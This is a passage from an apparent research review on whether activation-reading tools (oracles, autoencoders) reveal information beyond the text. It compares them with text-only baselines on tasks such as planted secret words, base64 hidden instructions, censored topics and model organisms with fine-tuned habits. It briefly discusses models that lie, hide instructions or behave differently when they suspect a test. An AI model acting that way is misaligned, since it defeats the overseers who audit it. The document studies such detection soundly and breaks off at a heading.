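2. They ran it on activations from the feature-extraction snippets, which were not in its training data.
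3. They gave the rebuilt snippet and the question to Llama 3, without any activations.
4. They compared its answers with those of the readers.

With activations from every token, the inverter recovered the snippets almost word for word. It scored 95 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. From a single activation, the best inverter scored only 13 on Llama 3 and 4 on Ministral. It usually kept the structure of a snippet but got the names wrong. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

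Llama 3 averaged 0.64 on the snippets rebuilt from all the activations, the same as on the original text, so text inversion alone could produce the trained reader's average score. On the snippets rebuilt from a single activation, it averaged about 0.30. Patchscopes scored 0.38 with its many attempts per item, but only about 0.10 when it had to inject a layer-15 activation at one fixed layer. Under similar conditions, then, answering from a bad copy of the text scored about three times as high as reading the activation directly. The errors also fit the text-inversion explanation. Answers from the bad copies were right for 49% of athletes' sports, which can often be guessed from the rest of the sentence, but for only 5% of constellations.

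Li and colleagues say that inversion always did better than the readers when both used a single layer. But in their own figures, the trained reader scored higher than inversion on sports (0.83 against 0.76) and positions (0.68 against 0.58). The experiment shows that inversion is enough to get most of the right answers, but it doesn't show that the trained reader used inversion.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, deliberately designed a reader around this suspected fault. Their inverter rebuilds a text of up to 64 tokens from its last activation without seeing any question, and a separate model, Qwen3-32B, answers from the rebuilt text. On questions about the gist and details of texts read by Llama 3.1 8B, the first version scored 0.458, compared with 0.475 for Pan and colleagues' reader and 0.423 for an activation oracle. Zhao and colleagues then trained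 the inverter towards reconstructions that preserved names and numbers and led to good answers, and after four rounds it scored 0.608.

Some of that gain may come from the grading, because Qwen3-32B both supplied the training rewards and graded the final test. The questions were also all about the text, so they couldn't reveal privileged information. But the result still sets a useful minimum. An oracle that does worse than inversion on questions like these fails to report much of the text its activation contains, so its wrong answers are weak evidence about what the target model represented.

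### Running the reader with nothing injected

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Karvonen and colleagues' released oracles on safety-relevant tasks. One task concerned Qwen3, a Chinese model that lies about or refuses to discuss some subjects it knows about, such as the Tiananmen Square killings. They hoped an oracle could report what the model was withholding, but the oracle is itself a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3 and could draw on its own knowledge of the same facts.

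They therefore ran the oracle with and without activations, and gave the transcript to an ordinary copy of Qwen3. The table shows how many of three attempts detected censorship for each setup.

| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle, nothing injected | Ordinary model with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tiananmen Square | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Uyghur detention camps | 2 | 2 | 2 |

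The oracle succeeded in five of nine attempts with activations and seven of nine without them. Nine attempts are too few to show that activations made it worse, but seven successes with nothing injected show that it didn't need activations. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that training the oracle to answer all kinds of questions had partly undone the censorship it inherited from Qwen3. A placebo test using an activation from another prompt might not have revealed that the oracle could succeed without activations, because the wrong activation can disrupt a reader that would answer correctly with none. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a conference version of the work, recommends the no-activation test as a standard check.

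### Why a reasoning model changes course

Knowledge of the world helps less in explaining why a model backtracks, that is, stops partway through its reasoning to check or change something. In one of Jakkli and colleagues' examples, Qwen3 32B arrives at −4006 and then writes that it should verify the last step. They collected 2,300 instances of backtracking, mostly ones where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. They gave the oracle the activations from a few tokens around each instance and asked whether the model was uncertain, lacked information or was considering alternatives.

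A grading model judged about 230 of the oracle's answers (10%) to be both correct and specific. Jakkli and colleagues then discarded every case where a language model could give the right answer from the preceding text. About 100 answers (4% of the turns) remained.

The oracle could have got those 100 right without reading the model's state, because the filter removes only the answers that one text-only model got right on one attempt. Suppose a second text-only model replaced the oracle and also got 230 answers right. If the filtering model got half of those right, 115 would remain, even though no activations were involved. Running a text-only model's answers through the same filter would show how many to expect to remain by chance. The filter also leaves out turns where the text-only model was right and the oracle was wrong, so it can't show which is better overall.

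Jakkli and colleagues made a more direct comparison on 181 turns. A language model that saw only the tokens whose activations the oracle had received got none right, but it got 51 right when it also saw the user's prompt. They report that the oracle beat both results. The comparison would be unfair if the 181 were turns on which the oracle had already succeeded, but the jump from 0 to 51 is informative either way. An activation depends on all the earlier tokens, so a text-only model that sees just the token "Wait" has much less information than the oracle.

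The same problem affects two of the tasks on which the oracle beat the text-only baseline. In the first, the oracle chose the correct reason for a backtrack from four options 66% of the time, and a language model did so 47% of the time. There were only 15 questions, so the gap is about three answers, and the language model saw only fragments such as "? Wait". The second task was to predict nearby tokens in the model's reasoning. It was scored by F1, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true tokens they cover. The oracle scored 0.38 on following tokens and 0.45 on preceding ones, compared with 0.30 and 0.20 for a language model given the same fragments. The oracle's biggest lead was on preceding tokens, where text inversion should help most.

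A third task gives better evidence that the oracle picks up information beyond the text. Jakkli and colleagues added a small amount of a "pirate" vector to the target model's activations, too little to noticeably change its reply. A language model that read the reply found nothing unusual, but the oracle described the target model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea".

### More activations, and a better-trained baseline

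*Current activation oracles are hard to use* gave the oracle only a few activations at each turn. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that this understates what the oracle can do, because the reasons for backtracking may be spread over dozens of tokens. They tested the original oracle for a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, on a similar task. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with the final activation alone, and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. The oracle matched the text-only baseline, Qwen3 8B with the full text, when given about 20 activations and passed it with 50.

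This is a fairer comparison than one with text fragments, and it weakens any conclusion from the earlier failures. But the result still has two possible explanations, because fifty activations carry more of the model's state than one and also make the text much easier to rebuild, as the inverter's BLEU scores showed. Inversion alone shouldn't let the oracle beat a baseline that has the full text, unless the oracle is better at the task. It might be, since its training included questions about a model's behaviour, while the baseline was an ordinary chat model.

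The cleanest baseline would therefore be a model trained on the same questions and answers as the oracle, but given text instead of activations. Bauer and colleagues trained one once, early in their project, and it performed similarly to the oracle, but they were too unsure of the run to present it as strong evidence.

Even a reliable tie between the text-trained model and the oracle would be hard to interpret. The text-trained model starts as a copy of the target, so it computes similar activations when it reads the same text. It could therefore use the same internal information as the oracle without anyone injecting it. Bauer and colleagues conclude that if such a model matched the oracle on every task, oracles would offer no advantage for monitoring. They would still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains, or for examining a model that differs from the reader.

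### Agents that investigate a model

In practice an auditor would have the text and the reader together. The relevant measure is then the improvement from adding the reader:

uplift = score with text and reader − score with text alone

Two studies measured something like this with AI agents as the auditors, and got opposite results.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) asked agents to work out what 33 test models had been fine-tuned to do. Some had been fine-tuned to treat false claims about baking cakes as true, and others to give risky financial advice. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts, took the difference between their activations at the first five tokens, and averaged it over the texts. They read this average difference with Patchscopes, which produced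 words such as "culinary" for one of the cake models. They also added the difference back to the fine-tuned model's activations, which made the model generate text resembling its training data.

One agent, based on GPT-5, received these results and could send up to five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. The text-only baseline agent could send 50 prompts but had no information from activations. A grading model scored both agents' conclusions from 1 to 5.

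| | With activation differences, 5 prompts | Chat only, 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Found the broad aim (grade 2 or higher) | 91% | 39% |
| Found specific details (grade 4 or higher) | 30% | 1% |

With no prompts at all, the agent with activation differences still found the broad aim for 82% of the models.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, looked at odd behaviour that nobody had planted. When Gemma 3 27B explained a short program, it said in 26 of 30 replies that the call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. The true range is 2 to 11. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When an investigating agent changed them to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

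The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into a prediction task. A second agent saw a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. It either had the transcript alone or could also make five calls to a tool: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the agents had these AUC scores (0.5 is guessing):

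| Predicting agent | Transcript only | With oracle | With language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No agent performed better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone, and two of the tools significantly lowered Gemini's performance. More calls, more token positions and an overnight automated search for better prompts made no difference. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3 8B.

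The agents did use the tools, which changed Opus's answer on 8% to 16% of claims. Most changes were towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. With the language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. When the descriptions didn't mention a cause, the agent seems to have taken this as evidence that there was none. A placebo condition, with descriptions taken from a different transcript, would show whether the content of the real descriptions produced this shift or whether any uninformative descriptions would have produced it.

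### Why the two studies disagree

The biggest difference is whether the text already contained the answer. Web texts about unrelated subjects contain nothing about false baking facts, so a reading that mentions baking stands out. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues point out that simply looking for a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the text therefore works on models with planted secrets. With natural behaviour, the cause is usually already in the prompt. The agent can see the names "max" and "min" there, but it needs to know whether they caused the mistake.

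The tools rarely provided that. Among 479 claims in which the edit did change Gemma's behaviour, the language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only three. Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47% of these claims, but also for 30% of the claims in which the edit had no effect, and they barely improved predictions made from the transcript. Some clues were misleading. Gemma once filled in the name of a Twitch streamer, "xqc", which the user had never mentioned and which Gemma had copied from an unrelated default setting. The descriptions suggested that Gemma was listing famous streamers, so the agent wrongly predicted that editing the setting would change nothing.

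Fine-tuning on a single subject also makes planted secrets unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues argue that when every training document has the same theme, the model learns to represent that theme all the time, even on unrelated text. They tested this by removing the average difference from the activations. All three models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. When they trained on equal amounts of fine-tuning text and unrelated text, none of the agents averaged above grade 2. A large uplift on such models may therefore reflect how researchers made them more than how well the tools would work on an ordinary model.

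The studies also gave their agents different kinds of access. Minder and colleagues' agent saw how the model wrote after an intervention on its activations and had the original model for comparison. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues let their agent read activations but not change them, because an agent that could intervene might run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

That restriction points to a bias in their test. Every correct answer came from editing a prompt, so the behaviour always had a cause that someone could find without looking inside the model. In a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers argues that the tools are more likely to help where such edits are impractical. For example, it is very hard to write a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone,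 so it is hard to test by editing prompts whether a model refrained from serious harm only because it suspected a test. The researcher still counts the result as evidence against the tools, because they could have helped here and didn't.

Anthropic uses these tools in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. In their blog post on the study, Karvonen and colleagues say that most of the case studies in those reports lack a comparison with someone who only read the transcript, so readers generally can't tell how much the tools added. They tried a version of this comparison on four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had helped explain strange behaviour, such as answering an English prompt in Russian. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked them to guess the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the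 models' first three guesses at least six times out of ten. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have hinted at them, but the results still suggest that the tool was confirming fairly obvious hypotheses.

Agents can also be right without using their tools, by recalling published results or guessing. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that runs experiments to work out what the parts of a network do. Its conclusions agreed fairly well with six published analyses, but the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised at least one of them and could guess others from superficial cues. This is another reason why a baseline agent without tools is necessary.

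### When the scores are equal

A reader may be using the activation even if it scores the same as a text-only model. Pan and colleagues' reader wasn't given the snippets that named the countries, so it could hardly have got 79% of the currencies right without using the activations. The tie shows that feature extraction can't reveal privileged information.

A reader and a text-only model can also get the same score by answering different questions correctly. Suppose each gets 64 of 100 questions right, but only 50 of these are the same questions. Together they answer 78 correctly, so an auditor who could tell which to trust would gain from having both. Comparing the two scores misses this gain, but measuring uplift can detect it. Some of the 14 answers that only the reader got right may be lucky guesses, so the calculation needs to be repeated with a second text-only model in place of the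 reader.

A higher score for the reader is meaningful only if the baseline had all the relevant text and similar training, and if the activations could add something to that text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes this last condition in a formal definition, under which a monitor that reads activations can outperform a transcript monitor only on information that is in the activations but not in the input. Secrets fine-tuned into a model's weights meet that condition. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, three models with different secret words received identical text and produced three different readings, which no text-only baseline could match. Li and colleagues created a similar gap between activations and text by teaching target models invented facts about people, and Jakkli and colleagues did so by changing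 a model's earlier reasoning while keeping the same tokens at the point of reading.

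## Facts that only the model, or only the reader, knows

A reader that starts as a copy of its target shares most of the target's knowledge, so researchers have to make the two models' knowledge differ to find out which one a right answer came from.

| What the two models know | What the reader's answer can show |
|---|---|
| Both know the same fact | Nothing about its source |
| Only the target knows the fact | A right answer came from the activation, unless it was a lucky guess |
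| Each learned a conflicting fact | The answer matches one source or the other |
| Only the reader knows the fact | A right answer came from the reader |

Conflicting facts are especially useful because wrong answers are informative too.

### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues built a dataset called PersonaQA for this purpose. It describes 72 fictional people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned a target model on these texts. They made three versions:

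- In the stereotyped version, the details suit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket and biryani.
- In the shuffled version, the names stay the same but the details move between people. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the invented version, the names and details are all new words. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes Zephyrball.

In each test, the target model's only input was a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz". The reader received the activations and had to complete a phrase about the person's country or tastes. Text inversion can recover the name from these activations, but the sentence contains none of the answers.

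With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained reader of Pan and colleagues named the right country for 72% of people in the stereotyped version, 3% in the shuffled version and none in the invented version. A text-only model was right for 36% of people in the stereotyped version. The reader's lead there is not necessarily evidence of privileged information, because any language model could guess Pakistan from the name Mohammad Aziz.

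The same experiment with Ministral 8B shows how badly a text-only baseline can mislead. The reader got every country right in the stereotyped version but only 1% in the shuffled version. The text-only model got 3% in the stereotyped version, where most of its replies were refusals or chat that ran past the 20-token limit. Comparing the two on the stereotyped version alone would wrongly attribute the reader's 97-point advantage to the activations.

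Li and colleagues then graded the answers for the shuffled target against the stereotyped facts, which that target had never learned. These are the trained reader's scores with Llama:

| | Stereotyped target, stereotyped facts | Shuffled target, shuffled facts | Shuffled target, stereotyped facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
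| Music genre | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The last column shows that the reader answered mostly from the name, and the first column also suggests this. If the reader had been using the target's knowledge, it should have given more stereotyped answers when the target had learned the stereotyped facts. It gave fewer for four of the six attributes and slightly more only for food. So even the 72% is not evidence that the fine-tuned facts reached the reader.

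Patchscopes was an apparent exception in the shuffled version, largely because it again had many attempts at each question. It got 24% of sports and 27% of board games right, compared with 3% and 0% for the text-only model. When Li and colleagues gave the text-only model the same number of attempts, it got 19% right on both. Repeated guesses can succeed because there are only so many popular sports, and shuffling them between people doesn't change how common each one is.

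### When only the reader knows the facts

The zeros in the invented version are harder to interpret. The target had learned these facts fairly well, completing between 50% and 92% of them, depending on the attribute, when prompted directly. But to report one, the reader had to spell out a word it had never seen, such as "Zephyrball". The reader may have failed to find the fact in the activation, or found something there that it had no word for.

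Li and colleagues therefore made a larger invented world with 200 people and at most ten possible values for each attribute. They trained the target on facts about everyone and the reader on facts about only some of the people, so that the reader would learn the vocabulary. They then tested the reader on people who appeared only in the target's training data. The trained reader's average score rose from zero to 0.24, and Patchscopes' average score rose to 0.35.

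A reverse test shows that those scores mean little. The reader had still learned the facts of the invented world, but the target was now the original Llama, which had not. Every question was therefore a placebo question, because the target's activations couldn't contain the answer. A reader that reported only what the target had learned would have scored zero.

| Average over six attributes | Target knows the invented world | Target doesn't |
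|---|---|---|
| Trained reader | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Both readers scored at least as well when the target model lacked the knowledge being tested. The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because Li and colleagues describe the names in the reverse test as ones the reader knew. Even so, if a reader scores 0.27 on a target without the knowledge, its score of 0.24 on a target with the knowledge isn't evidence that it read that knowledge from the target's activations.

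Much of the score probably comes from guessing from the right vocabulary, rather than from the reader reporting its own knowledge of these people, as Li and colleagues conclude. With ten possible values or fewer, always naming the most common one would be right at least 10% of the time. If the reader had recovered each name and looked up the person in its own weights, it should have done much better. Before its training as a reader, it could complete 93% of favourite foods and 97% of favourite sports when prompted directly, compared with 45% and 26% in the reverse test.

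### Whether the facts were in the activations

A reader can't report a fact that the activation doesn't contain. A model may store Gravos Brixuna's favourite food in its weights but retrieve it only when a question requires it, so the activations from "My name is Gravos Brixuna" may not contain it.

Li and colleagues looked for the facts by training a linear probe on layer-15 activations from the last token of each person's name. On people left out of training, the probe's accuracy averaged about 25%, ranging from 18% for countries to 38% for foods. Guessing evenly among ten values would give 10%. The score for countries was low because the target model could complete only 20% of those facts. For the other five attributes, the target could complete between 78% and 97%, far more than the probe recovered.

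The probe was trained on only 160 people, with 4,096 numbers for each, so its low scores don't prove that the facts were missing. But nobody has shown that the facts were there either, so the readers' failures on PersonaQA are weak evidence that they can't read such facts in general. The conflicting answers are a problem whether or not the facts were there. If the activation held nothing about France, the reader couldn't have read "France" from it, but answering "Pakistan" as though the activation contained it was still an error.

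### Secrets that only the target knows

Activation oracles have done better with information that only the target model has. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from the original models and applied them unchanged to fine-tuned copies. The oracles scored 21% on the Taboo words, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. This is strong evidence that they got the words from the activations, because each word is missing even from the fine-tuning text.

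In another test, a fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B received an extra instruction in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. The model had learned to follow such instructions without revealing them. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method, which used the logit lens to convert activations directly into the words they make most likely.

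Karvonen and colleagues say that none of these secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone, but this is doubtful for the hidden instruction, because base64 has no key and many language models can decode it. A reader that rebuilt the encoded text might decode it without learning anything about the target's state. The secret word is better evidence despite its lower score, because rebuilding the text would not reveal it.

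Neither result shows that an auditor needs to look inside the model. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the best method that used only prompts beat the oracle. That method made the target continue a user message that began with words like "The secret is".

The scores also depend on how the researcher uses the reader. An oracle trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions named 4.4% of the Taboo words when it received activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% when it received only the activation where the reply begins. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of getting an answer and a confidence level from four oracles on the secret-word task. Scoring each word on a list of candidates was more accurate than free-text answers for every oracle. Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal.

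### PersonaQA with activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues also tested their oracles on PersonaQA. The original dataset wasn't public, so they rebuilt the shuffled version, in which Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy and like jollof rice, with 100 people and 50,000 texts. Oracles for the three open models answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained readers. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. In Li and colleagues' shuffled test, the trained reader averaged between 3% and 4% over the six attributes.

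The reader's training is one likely reason for the difference. Li and colleagues trained their reader only on questions from Pan and colleagues. *Building Better Activation Oracles* argues that the answers to these questions are often hard to retrieve from the activations, so training on them rewards little beyond text inversion and may encourage guessing. Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle for Qwen3 8B did poorly on PersonaQA when trained only on these questions, and much better after they added classification and context prediction. But training can't explain the high score on Haiku, where every training mixture did about equally well.

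The choice of layer may matter too. Li and colleagues averaged their scores over layers 1 to 15. Karvonen and colleagues took activations from the middle of the model, and found that performance on classification tasks fell sharply when they used very early layers instead. An average that includes those layers would understate how well a reader can do with the best layer. The studies also used different target models, taught the facts in different formats and worded their questions differently, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

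It is also unclear how much of the 14% came from the activations. The 5% is a score for untrained readers, which often fail to answer in a usable form. An oracle that has learned to give short, plausible answers will correctly guess more of the common sports and foods by luck. Running the same trained oracle on the original model, which has never learned anything about Ahmed Hassan, would give a fairer baseline. Grading the answers against the unshuffled facts would also show how often the oracle relied on the name.

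The target models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions on the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. For Llama and Qwen, the oracle did better on the yes-or-no questions than the fine-tuned model it was reading. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the oracle may access information that the target has trouble using in that format. If so, a correct reading can fail to predict how the target will answer.

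### Whether models explain themselves best

Researchers can also keep the target fixed and change the reader. If readers rely only on rebuilt text and general knowledge, a different model of similar ability should explain the target as well as a copy of the target does. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by fine-tuning several models to explain one target. They used the results of standard interpretability experiments as the correct answers.

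| Task and target | Copy of the target | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a feature of Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 |
| Describe a whole activation of Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 | 21.1 |
| Predict Qwen3 8B's output after activation patching | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Predict Qwen3 8B's answer after removal of a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 |

The different model is Qwen3 8B in the first two rows and Llama 3.1 8B in the last two. The first row gives a grading model's score out of 100. The second shows how well the description predicts where the activation's direction is active, as a correlation multiplied by 100. The last two give the percentage of predictions that were exactly correct. Without the special training, Qwen3 8B got only 5.0% and 8.9% on the tasks in the last two rows, so the copies could not explain themselves before it.

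The advantage seems to come more from similarity to the target than from being the same model. Llama 3 8B, the target's predecessor, scored 77.0 and 49.3 on the first two tasks, about the same as the copy. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 12.6 on whole activations when it had to learn the conversion between the two models' formats from scratch, and 33.8 when the researchers trained the conversion first. Part of what looks like self-knowledge therefore comes from compatible formats.

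In the hint task, the explainer reads a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: B" and predicts what the target would answer without the hint. The task doesn't involve activations. A copy of the target can do this well because it would tend to answer the same way. Relying on its own knowledge and habits helps the explainer here because they still match the target's. In the shuffled PersonaQA test, fine-tuning had changed the target, so the reader's own knowledge produced wrong answers.

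Other studies of self-explanation disagree, though they mostly test predictions of behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped other models predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a model in a different family, even when that model was stronger. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) also reports that a model trained to explain itself described its current behaviour better than an outside explainer did. But Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, and found that each model's behaviour was predicted as well by the other model as by itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a model explaining itself, and concluded that the explainer's general ability mattered at least as much. So a reader's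 success on its own target is not enough to establish that it has special access to that target.

### Whether planted secrets are too easy to read

A tool that can read secrets fine-tuned into a model may not work on ordinary models, because training on a single subject leaves unusually readable traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that mixing in other data mostly removed these traces, so Karvonen and colleagues used Taboo models whose fine-tuning data was 90% general chat.

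Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that this precaution is unreliable. They trained 61 small models to have one of three habits: giving false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and tried to get models with the same habit to show it about equally often. An activation oracle then described how each model's activations on unrelated prompts differed from the original model's. A second language model, which wasn't told the habit, tried to identify it from these descriptions.

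Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data substantially lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, substantially raised it in two, and made little difference in the other four. Distillation, which here meant training a fresh model on the replies of a teacher model that already had the habit, had a larger effect. The habit was identifiable in 16.3% of attempts with distilled models, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. When the teacher had learned the habit from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the figure was only 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that much direct training data has an unnatural style that leaves its own traces, while a distilled model learns from its teacher's ordinary replies.

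To find out how often the procedure would produce a match by accident, they took the judge that looks for one habit and applied it to readings of models with another. Submarines are a negative-control outcome for a model that has learned only to favour Italian food. At the earlier of the two layers they tested, the estimated upper limits on false matches were:

- 6.4% for the submarine judge on Italian-food models
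- 3.6% for the submarine judge on cake models
- 2.7% for the Italian-food judge on submarine models

At the later layer, the limit was 0% in every direction. Nearly all the false matches came from a single prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines, which could easily lead an oracle to talk about the military. Accidental matches of this kind could explain an average success rate of 5.6%, but 41.1% is far too high.

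The main scores average the verdicts of a lenient judge, which accepts any clear sign of the right topic, and a judge with specific criteria for each habit. The cross-check used only the second kind, so the lenient judge may produce more false matches. Szablewski and colleagues also left out the comparison between cakes and Italian food, the two habits a judge would be most likely to confuse, because those models shared test prompts, which would have broken the statistical assumptions. A low average can also hide exceptions, such as the words "book" and "song" in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*.

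## Keeping the text the same while the model's state changes

Researchers can also test a reader on a model with no planted secret by taking activations from the same tokens in two situations where the model's internal state should differ. Suppose a model writes "Wait" after a correct calculation in one run and after a mistaken one in another. A reader that is given only the activation for "Wait", and recovers only that word from it, must give the same answer both times. If a reader's answers correctly distinguish the two runs, it must have used something else in the activation.

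Even when the token "Wait" stays the same, the tool's answers may change because of the earlier text. The activation at "Wait" depends on every earlier token, and the experimenter changed those tokens, so the tool could recover a few words of the calculation and answer from those. Changed answers are therefore harder to interpret than unchanged ones, because the tool may have detected the model's state or just the earlier text. Unchanged answers are evidence against the tool, provided that the two activations really differed in the relevant way.

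*Building Better Activation Oracles* uses a test of this kind, called "activation sensitivity", which gives an oracle the same tokens from different earlier contexts and scores it on whether its answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement with their newer oracles and consider the test relatively clean. But an oracle that had only become better at recovering earlier text would also score higher.

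### A swimming pool without dimensions

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues applied the design to problems with missing information. They wrote 25 pairs of problems. In one pair, the complete version describes a swimming pool 25 metres long and 10 metres wide. The incomplete version gives the pool's floor area, 250 square metres, but not its length or width. The target model reasoned through both versions. The researchers picked out 54 short stretches of reasoning that don't reveal which version the model had, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

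| Condition | Problem | Tokens at the reading point | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| B | Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| C | Incomplete | Copied from A | 57% |

In condition C, the problem is still incomplete, but its tokens match those in A, and the rate drops to A's level. Without C, the oracle would have seemed to have some ability to detect missing information. It classified A and C alike in 53 of 54 cases. The percentages correspond to 32 cases in A and 31 in C, so in the one disagreement the oracle reported a gap in the complete problem and none in the incomplete one.

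The 59% in condition A are all false alarms. Using A and C, a report of missing information has a likelihood ratio of 0.57 / 0.59, or about 0.97, which makes it worthless as evidence. The oracle also almost never named the missing fact. The post reports 0 of 54 cases in the main text and 1 of 54 in the opening summary. The 1 may be a mix-up with the single case where the classification changed, but either number leads to the same conclusion.

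The test can't establish that the oracle missed something readable in the activations. The model's reasoning about the incomplete problems was visibly confused, but the model may not have represented that confusion while processing a phrase like "No, because it's a", especially when the phrase came from a run without any confusion. A probe trained to tell A from C could have checked whether the difference was readable, but the post doesn't report one for this task.

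Bauer and colleagues adapted the task to use questions where the target model lacks a key fact and doesn't detect the gap. This makes a correct answer harder to interpret, because a reader that reports the gap may have found it by working through the problem itself.

### Arithmetic at identical tokens

Splicing isn't always necessary, because chat software inserts the same few tokens before every reply to mark the start of the assistant's turn. Jakkli and colleagues gave the target model arithmetic problems, switched off its step-by-step reasoning, and had the oracle read the activations at these tokens just before the model answered. Any information about the answer had to come from the model's state or from traces of the problem.

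The oracle gave nearly the same replies to every problem. Its stock answer was "the number 10". When asked what the model was planning to answer, it usually replied "value of 12", though it gave 123456789 for a problem whose answer was 2,408. According to the post, its output contained the same made-up numbers even for 1 + 1.

Jakkli and colleagues caution that the oracle may have a constant bias towards these numbers while still ranking the right one high among its alternatives, and they did not test this rigorously. (A dispute over the oracle's near-chance score at detecting sycophancy involves a similar issue.) An experimenter could check by comparing the probability the oracle gives to "909" when it reads the problem with that answer to the probability it gives when it reads a different problem.

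The target may also not have worked out −8,369 before it began to write, leaving no answer to read, but that can't explain the failure on 1 + 1. The repeated numbers look like default answers. Text inversion can't explain them, because the oracle gave them even with activations from the whole prompt, where a reader that rebuilt "1 + 1" could have done the addition itself.

### Editing the reasoning

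The oracle did respond to earlier text in another test. Jakkli and colleagues took cases where it had correctly explained why a model was about to backtrack. They edited the preceding reasoning to introduce a different problem, and kept the tokens at the reading point the same. Many edits were unusable because the model stopped backtracking or backtracked for an unrelated reason. That left 15 cases:

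- In 8, the oracle gave the new reason correctly.
- In 5, it gave the same response as before.
- In 2, it changed its answer but got the new reason wrong.

In one of the successes, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. In the original version, it used the identity (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², and the oracle's output described the model as exploring algebraic identities. In the edited version, it checked only the last digit, and the oracle's output described the model as uncertain about the result "beyond the last digit". The tokens at the reading point were a full stop and "Wait," in both versions.

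The oracle can't have got these answers from "Wait". But in the edited version the words "units digit" came just before the reading point, and in all eight successes the oracle restated a word from that position. It could therefore have answered from the nearby text alone, which is the gap in the design. The model was probably concerned about the other digits, since it went on to suggest checking another one, so the oracle's answer may well have been true. A harder test would use only edits whose consequences don't yet appear in the text.

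An experimenter can also change the state with an instruction. In *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, models copy a fixed sentence while following an instruction to think about something unrelated, such as bread, and the reading tools get activations only from the copied sentence. A commenter on the post points out that these activations may only reflect that bread is relevant to the instruction, so earlier text can affect the activations here as well.

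### Steering the target model

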